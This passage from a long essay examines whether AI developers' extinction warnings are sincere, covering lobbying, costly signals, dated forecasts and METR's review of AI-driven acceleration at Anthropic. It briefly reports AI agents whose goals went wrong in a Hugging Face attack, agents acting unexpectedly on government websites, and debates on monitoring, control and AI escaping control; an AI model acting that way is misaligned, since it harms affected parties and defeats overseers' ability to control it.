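If developers' warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, developers should support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. As Hot Air describes them, a developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. The principles would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. These rules would restrict Anthropic's most valuable work. They would barely affect a start-up without a frontier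 model until it tried to build one, but then they might well stop it from catching up. The proposals are therefore consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest.

Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, wrote in *AI #191* that it was similar to the FRONTIER Act, another proposed law, but weaker. According to an Axios story summarised by Dnews, the draft would also have made federal rules override state rules, a policy Anthropic had previously opposed. One of Anthropic's leaders later distanced themselves from parts of the draft, and the company says it doesn't want to override state laws unless the national standards are strong enough.

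A company that exaggerated the danger to burden its rivals with regulation should want a tough bill. Supporting a weak bill that replaces fifty sets of state rules suggests the more ordinary aim of making rules cheap and easy to follow. That is also self-interest, and it would be a form of regulatory capture if Anthropic got its way. But it would be a reason to think the company plays down the danger when it talks to lawmakers, rather than exaggerates it.

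### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again talking about existential risk at the expense of present dangers, such as military AI that armed forces already use to kill people. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI developers with cigarette companies, whose executives decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the opposite and flood the public with talk of harms that might happen later.

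If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, people who hear them should become less concerned about those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They published their plans beforehand so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis later. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about what worried them.

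Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so worry about one danger evidently doesn't have to reduce worry about another. Participants were already much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after reading headlines, whereas Shoker is complaining about what gets discussed. Newspapers have limited space and senators have limited time, so discussion of extinction could push military AI off a committee's schedule even if every member remained worried about both.

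Events since September give this version little support. The Korea Times says that AI arguably helped to bring about a Democratic landslide in the November midterm elections, led by candidates sceptical of data centres. If developers were hoping that talk of extinction would distract voters from data centres, they failed. The Associated Press also lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects developers would like to avoid. But those hacks are the main evidence that AI can escape control, so a company that wanted people to forget them would be unwise to keep warning about loss of control.

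### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He supports his claim about unaffiliated experts with the AI Impacts survey and the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is an imperfect example, because he worked for Google until he left to give his warnings. This is still good evidence that the industry didn't invent the fear, but without a matching survey of people inside the companies, it is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as" worried.

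Agreement from independent experts also doesn't answer Serazio, because developers can still benefit from repeating a warning that people with no financial stake share. Toothpaste companies, for example, make money by repeating the advice to brush, even though dentists who own no shares in those companies give it too.

Alexander's evidence that the leaders' concern came before their commercial interest is strong in Amodei's case. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed strategy for dealing with the danger from AI. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the concern to sell Claude. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was worried about an arms race and hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate.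 He was asking for much the same thing in 2026.

A sincere belief can become useful later, though. A woman who gives up meat for moral reasons might open a vegetarian restaurant ten years afterwards. Her belief is sincere, but she now loses money if people decide that eating meat is fine. She has hired staff who agree with her, and she will probably accept good arguments for a tax on beef more readily than bad news about vegetarian food. She would also have several new reasons to dismiss any doubts about her views.

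Amodei is in a similar position. His reputation is now so valuable to Anthropic that the company's filing lists it among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). He had little to gain from what he said in 2013, so it is better evidence than what he says now.

Amodei also owns billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares, which gives him a strong reason to think that the danger is manageable, at least if Anthropic manages it. So a reader should be most suspicious of the belief that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should therefore keep building it, because that belief lets him fear AI and still keep his company.

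The warnings have caused trouble for the companies. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Dnews reports that even lawmakers who favour AI want the companies to stop making apocalyptic predictions, and that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of spreading panic. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the filing's words about existential risk in a letter to Amodei questioning Anthropic's share sale, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*.

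Investors seem to have minded less, since Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above the price it had set. Companies also sometimes adopt bad strategies, so the fact that a plot would be foolish makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. Alexander is right that nobody at Anthropic invented the danger as a marketing plan, but "clearly false" is too strong if it also covers the claim that the companies have found their own warnings convenient.

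### What a sacrifice shows

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, whether or not they believe it. A costly signal is an act that is believable because it requires a sacrifice an insincere person would rarely make.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people speak about the dangers of AI and 1,000 of them are sincere. If 60 per cent of the sincere people and 50 per cent of the insincere ones say that AI could kill everyone, then 600 sincere people and 500 insincere ones say it. Hearing someone say it should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the speaker is sincere only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

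Suppose also that 5 per cent of the sincere people make a large sacrifice for their stated beliefs, such as giving up a fortune, and only 0.5 per cent of the insincere ones do. That makes 50 sincere people and 5 insincere ones, so someone who makes the sacrifice has a 91 per cent chance of being sincere.

| What the speaker does | Sincere people who do it | Insincere people who do it | Chance that he is sincere |
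|---|---|---|---|
| Says AI could kill everyone | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Makes a large sacrifice | 50 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Makes no large sacrifice | 950 of 1,000 | 995 of 1,000 | 49% |

Most sincere people never give up a fortune for their beliefs, so a researcher who stays at Anthropic is only very slightly more likely to be insincere than one the reader knows nothing about. Evan Hubinger's decision to keep his job there is therefore weak evidence about whether he means what he says.

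Daniel Kokotajlo is perhaps the clearest example of someone risking money to speak freely about AI. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Refusing gained him only the freedom to speak, so he would have had little reason to risk the money if he didn't care about speaking. He now runs a non-profit that warns about AI, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

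Coxon probably gave up more. Alexander estimates that he lost millions of dollars in shares, and he left about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, an odd time to leave if he mainly wanted money. He gained a huge audience, which some people would value highly, but he could hardly have counted on it. He also seems unlikely to have been advertising his two former employers, since he said that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports.

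Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence if we count only the money he gave up. He was 75 and already famous, and many people have retired by that age. But he also told the world that the work he is famous for might end in disaster, which few scientists enjoy doing.

None of this makes the three of them right. A man who gives away his house because he expects the world to end is almost certainly sincere, but he can still be mistaken.

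The reader who started with a 10 per cent chance of serious danger went up to 25 per cent when she took a researcher's warning at face value. If she had suspected him of lying, her estimate would have risen by less, and learning that he had given up a fortune could then raise it towards 25 per cent. It shouldn't rise much further, because being certain that he believes the warning gives her no further reason to believe it herself. At most, she could infer from the size of the sacrifice that he is more confident than she had thought.

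Resigning over AI risk is strong evidence that a person's warnings are sincere, but it hardly counts against the claim that they are projection. Someone who projects his own ambition onto machines believes what he says and might well give up his job over it. A critic therefore has to choose between accusing the same person of deceit and accusing him of delusion.

### Calling for a slowdown while building

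In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI* points out that Musk is building AI too. Critics of both men compare their statements with what their companies have done since.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some of their plans. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has also postponed the company's share sale until 2027, citing safety. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer and more secure.

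Developers have also kept building AI despite their warnings. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November, shortly before it listed its shares, and Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #194* as the best choice for the hardest tasks. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic's filing promises a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches. *We Did Warn You*, a satirical piece by therandomarchivist, says that in October the Washington Post found little evidence that executives' calls had slowed the industry as a whole.

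The pauses make the developers' warnings more credible because they required a sacrifice, though a smaller one than Kokotajlo's. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused training after its agents turned up on government websites, since lawmakers were watching. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic's next model would have been ready six weeks earlier without the pause. The pauses would be much more convincing if they lasted long enough for a rival to overtake the company that paused.

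Continuing to build AI while warning about it is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep going because stopping alone would only put it behind. Amodei says he wants all the frontier companies to slow down together. Someone who wants that might well keep building until they do, but so would someone who simply likes being ahead.

Some people who take the danger seriously don't accept this excuse. Alexander has defended what he calls plan C, in which the most careful companies build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race. The argument for both, he writes, is that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys",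 and so we should hurry. Mowshowitz argues more bluntly in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

Buterin's point matters here because a company would want to believe in plan C. It gives worried employees a reason to keep their jobs and shares and to worry about their rivals instead. Plan C could still be correct, but because it is so convenient, people inside the companies should probably ask for better evidence of it than they would for an idea that cost them money.

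Anthropic's spending gives it another reason to hurry. It has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing. Earlier reports of a draft filing put the figure at $518 billion or more and said the company couldn't cancel about 80 per cent of it. Common Dreams argues that commitments like these create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a different suspicion, that executives want a slowdown so they can spend less. Anthropic's commitments make that less likely, because it would still owe most of the money and would have fewer new products to earn it from.

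Anthropic's defence is that it has been calling for regulation for several years, as a spokesperson told the Associated Press. Amodei did ask the Senate for it in 2023, long before the share sale. In their letter to investors, the founders say they set up the company in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money made this easier.

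Having $80 billion in the bank might help Amodei's company keep his promise, because it can afford to wait longer than a company that needs to sell something next month. But it also has many new shareholders who want the share price to rise. Amodei gave up nothing on the day he made the promise. It will become evidence of whether he was sincere when keeping it means letting a competitor release a better model first.

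### People who are paid to be calm

Many of the people who dismiss the risk also have a large stake in AI. TIME, citing figures from The Information, reported that Andreessen's investment fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Start-ups lose most if regulation favours large companies, so Andreessen is also protecting his own business when he accuses others of being bootleggers.

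David Sacks, who dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to Trump. Huang was still running Nvidia and selling its chips when he attributed the warnings to ulterior motives, though he has since left the company.

Nvidia was also one of several chip makers that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale worth $26 billion. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, complains that the companies selling Anthropic its computing power are buying its stock, and that Anthropic then spends the money with them. So Nvidia makes money if Anthropic succeeds, regardless of whether Amodei or Huang is right about extinction.

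LeCun also runs an AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion. But LeCun's view, like Amodei's, predates his company. He was saying in 2019 that AI wouldn't want to take over the world, so he can't have invented the view to protect the company. He did work for Facebook at the time, which gave him some interest in being reassuring. Amodei's 2013 worries are therefore stronger evidence of sincerity, though they are no better as evidence about AI.

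Ignoring everyone with money in AI would exclude Amodei, Altman and Musk, who warn about its risks, but also Huang, Andreessen, Sacks and LeCun, who are more skeptical of such warnings. The people left would still disagree, with people like Bengio on the first side and Melanie Mitchell and Michael Vermeer on the second.

Few sceptics have made dramatic sacrifices, but that shouldn't count against them. An engineer who is frightened of AI can prove he means it by resigning, while one who isn't frightened has no such reason to leave. His staying doesn't show whether he has thought carefully about the danger or just wants his shares to rise in value.

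## Track records, and what insiders know that outsiders cannot check

Some sceptics have explained their reasons in enough detail that nobody needs to guess at their motives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, did so in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think AI is important, but that it will spread slowly enough, and remain controllable enough, for people to handle its dangers much as they handled those of earlier technologies. They make this case without calling worried people insecure.

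### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A better AI model has little effect on the world until someone turns it into a product and people reorganise their work around it.
2. People and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.
3. So even if the models improve quickly, their effects will probably spread over decades, which leaves time to notice problems and fix them.
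4. In the meantime, people can control AI systems without perfecting their goals. They can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and make it prove itself on small jobs before they give it large ones.

Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. The fourth step resembles how a bank treats its clerks. The bank can't make every clerk honest, so it limits how much each can withdraw and audits the accounts.

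The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports the fourth step and partly undermines it. By OpenAI's account, monitoring could have caught the agents in time even though their goals had gone wrong, but the company wasn't watching their reasoning, and such controls only help if companies use them, including in their own tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, replied with Scott Alexander in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025). They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted older technologies, and that the most dangerous stage doesn't depend on wide adoption. AI that speeds up AI research needs only one user, the company that built it. Even if hospitals took thirty years to adopt AI, that company could still end up with a system far more capable than anything it had planned for. The group doubts that people could control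 such a system without getting its goals right.

Several people from the two sides later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone soon built and deployed a system that could do nearly all mental work as well as people. Knowing whether that will happen soon would therefore change at least one side's conclusion.

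Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that runaway AI progress is under way. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he judged that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had stayed flat. If AI were about to take over AI research, one would expect newer models to be getting better at it.

Runaway progress would also require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. A company might then make two years' worth of progress at its old pace in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. If it instead made two years' worth every year, that would be a huge change, but not runaway progress.

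Public data show some acceleration in AI capabilities, but less clearly an explosive acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd asks whether Anthropic's Mythos model rose above the faster trend that began in early 2024. Outside estimates put it on that trend.

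### Dated forecasts

Developers, forecasters and critics have made some predictions about AI that are now old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, has collected many of these. Others come from OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI might escape human control.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
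|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI would outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals kept hiring; the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016 |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could use its text-writing model GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November 2019 |
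| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | A 2.3 per cent chance (superforecasters) or 8.6 per cent chance (experts) that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it in twelve | Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026 |
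| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI agents would score 85 per cent on a leading coding test by mid-2025 | The best score that summer was about 75 per cent |

(Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting public events.)

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it worried about misuse, then released larger versions in stages and published the full model after nine months. No disaster followed, and critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, but OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse the model, and it called the staged release an experiment. People have since used better models to produce spam and fake news, so OpenAI was worried about the right sort of misuse but probably overestimated how much GPT-2 would add to it. The episode is not evidence either way about whether AI could cause extinction.

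Hinton's mistake was mostly about jobs. He later said that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of analysing images, which is only part of a radiologist's work. His mistake gives Narayanan and Kapoor an excellent example of an impressive technology that did not replace the people in a profession, and it is also a reason to be wary of the dates Hinton predicts.

Even by the figures of his own company, Anthropic, what Amodei predicted happened later than he said it would. Anthropic is also about the most favourable place to test his prediction, because most other companies lack its engineers and its early access to Claude. Still, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits shortly before he spoke, so someone who dismissed his forecast as absurd would have been further from the truth than he was.

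The writers of *AI 2027* graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could put numbers on was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had expected. At that pace, a milestone they expected after 24 months would take about 37. They had an incentive to grade themselves generously, though they still concluded that they had been too fast. (As Palladium notes, 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032.)

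Forecasters with less at stake have tended instead to underestimate progress. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts thought AI was very unlikely to win a mathematics gold medal by 2025. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on a later panel it ran was substantially underestimating progress. So people who expected AI's capabilities to improve rapidly have often been too early, but they have done better than many who thought such improvement was decades away.

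### Why a good forecaster of AI may be a bad forecaster of disaster

Suppose an engineer in 1920 knew enough about engines to predict correctly how fast cars would go in 1970. To predict how many people would die on the roads, he would also have needed to foresee seat belts, traffic lights and drink-driving laws. Deaths per mile fell substantially even as cars got faster.

A researcher who correctly predicts what an AI model will be able to do next year hasn't shown that she can predict what it will do to the world. Her skill at the first task comes partly from practice, because she gets new test results every few months and can correct her mistakes, but nobody can practice predicting extinction that way.

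The Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament and found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about existential risk. We therefore can't use their accuracy on those predictions to decide which side to believe about catastrophe.

Waiting won't help much either. If everyone is still alive in 2036, Evan Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance (or slightly less), and Jensen Huang nearly 100 per cent. That difference is far too small to show that Hubinger was wrong.

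Forecasts of capability still matter. Some people dismiss the danger because they expect machines to remain incapable for decades. Forecasts like that have done badly, so these people should be less confident. People who dismiss the danger because they trust ordinary controls don't have this problem.

### The apocalypses that didn't arrive

In his Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor points to a much longer record of failed predictions. After the First World War, he says, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War was horrifying, but Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century.

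Later generations worried about radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources and a planet too hot to live on. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, but it didn't. Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened after about twenty or thirty years.

He finds the same mistake in each case. Intellectuals show, often quite rigorously, that a disaster is possible in principle. Then they or their followers jump to the conclusion that it will happen soon, using elaborate models with unjustified assumptions. There must be some amount of warming that would kill everyone, for example, but that doesn't mean the Earth is about to reach it.

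One objection is that people can only observe failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left if one came true.

The objection is correct about predictions of extinction, but many of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list were not about extinction. People would have noticed if mass starvation had swept the world in the 1970s, or if bombing had destroyed European civilisation but left some Europeans alive. Neither happened, so those predictions count against the people who made them. People can also test the mechanism behind a predicted catastrophe before the catastrophe happens. For example, Landau-Taylor says that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as models of nuclear winter predicted.

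To assess predictions of extinction, suppose there are 1,000 risky planets and 1,000 safe ones, and that each planet's inhabitants invent five dangerous technologies. Each technology has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone on a risky planet and a 1 per cent chance on a safe one. About 31 risky planets and 951 safe ones will survive all five. Historians on every surviving planet will report that no technology has caused extinction there, so the historical record looks the same on both kinds of planet. But about 97 per cent of the surviving planets are safe, so a historian who knew all this except which kind she lived on should probably guess that hers was safe.

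Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not the company.) Teruji Thomas argued against them in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). If Thomas is right, our survival is some evidence that past technologies were less dangerous than people feared. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a technology that can pursue goals could be dangerous in ways that a bomb isn't.

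Some warnings may also look like false predictions now because people listened to them and prevented the disaster. Landau-Taylor presents pollution as a problem that industry solved, but he also says that most wealthy countries made companies clean up in the 1970s. Industry stopped using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer partly because scientists had warned about them.

Landau-Taylor's argument is therefore a good reason to start with a low estimate when somebody predicts the end of the world, but not to refuse to raise it. He accepts this, since he thinks technology's power to destroy increases over time and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He asks anyone who predicts doom to explain why it would happen soon. For AI, a few companies hold much of the evidence about timing.

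### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Developers use models that the public has never seen. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. An employee who is more alarmed than an outside critic may be projecting, but he may also have worked with a model that the critic cannot use.

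METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, got an unusually close look at these models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

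METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR measured this with an index in which Anthropic combines many test results into a single score. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

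METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply begun to increase its training compute (the processing power used to train models) more quickly. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

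In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz treats the report as a sign that the world is running out of time. He puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also thinks the report rebuts the claim that the pace hasn't changed recently, because that claim depends on looking only at public models.

He is right that outsiders were missing something. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

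### What a sceptic can say about the doubling

A sceptic can doubt METR's conclusion without accusing METR of anything. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than other companies do.

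The index also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, unlike much of research. Infobae reports that METR itself says the index might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a speedup since then doesn't necessarily mean that progress is faster than ever.

The most dramatic number, and the least reliable, comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was right to treat this as very weak evidence, because in its earlier trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use the tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already asked Anthropic to explain a similar survey, including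 what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

Even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and AI speeds up half the work twelvefold but doesn't affect the other half. The first half shrinks from six months to two weeks, but the second still takes six months, so the project takes six and a half months, a little less than twice as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would still take six months. Naam and other sceptics can therefore accept a doubling without expecting an explosion. To expect one, they would have to think AI will soon do the other half too. METR saw some signs that AI working alone would play a larger role soon.

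### When the evidence is secret

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on hidden evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive. He added that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised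 Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

His reason makes sense if one shares his view of the danger, but a company that wanted to keep trade secrets would say the same thing. Anthropic may have had both motives, and an outsider can't tell how much it removed for each.

Earlier, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private one, which is evidence against the view that developers always exaggerate.

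METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders could not have reached that judgement from the public version of the risk report alone.

A reader who can't see the evidence has to decide how much to believe testimony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If only the company says it has, she might think the company would say so 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. Her estimate should then rise to 60 per cent.

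An inspector who has seen the data is harder to fool. If an outsider starts out thinking a doubling is 50 per cent likely, and believes METR would report one 60 per cent of the time if it had happened and 15 per cent of the time if it hadn't, such a report should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. If METR could publish everything and hostile experts found no mistake, she might lower the 15 per cent to 5, which would raise her estimate to about 92 per cent. In this example, secrecy lowers her estimate by about 12 percentage points, but she still has good reason to believe the report.

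She has another reason to take METR seriously. Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that they accepted the evidence too easily because it fit their expectations. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so a reader who could see all of it might still be unsure.

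Her confidence should also depend on which claim the secret evidence supports. METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. If she believes its conclusion, she should expect powerful systems to arrive sooner and companies to have less time to test them. But the report doesn't cover whether such systems would try to kill anyone, or whether they could.

Some of the secrecy is temporary. Outsiders could test GPT-2 once OpenAI released it, and if Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can check whether those models are as capable as their scores suggest. They still won't be able to check how much of the improvement came from AI, because that evidence is in Anthropic's internal records.

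## What evidence would settle the question, and how to act before it arrives

New evidence about AI might bring the two sides closer, but only if they disagree about something evidence can address, such as what will happen. If one side simply cares more about safety and the other about progress, another investigation of Anthropic's models won't help much.

### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two of the episodes were unavailable. In the September 2026 version of their study, two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning about AI into premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. This yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

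The models then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones to find premises that couldn't both be true. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other. Of the root disagreements, 40 per cent concerned causal claims, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present or past facts, and only 11 per cent values.

Yann LeCun said that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop defences as it does, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence for ever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether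 people could recover from a bad failure.

This is fairly encouraging, because research can test causal claims, and forecasts eventually come true or don't. But the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. The models found about 7,500 pairs of contradictory conclusions, but all of them came from the same 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so they are nothing like 7,500 independent disagreements. Guests also left many premises unstated, especially about values, and the models had to infer them. (Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and found no invented content.)

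Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons guests gave. They don't judge who is right or claim to know why anyone holds a view. Their method also couldn't detect projection. A guest who was projecting his own ambition onto machines would say that powerful machines will seek control, and the models would record that as a causal claim.

### Eight weeks of argument

Another way to find out what divides people is to have them work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes a technique in which researchers with clashing theories jointly design studies to test their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute adapted this technique to AI risk in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

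The project recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields) and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

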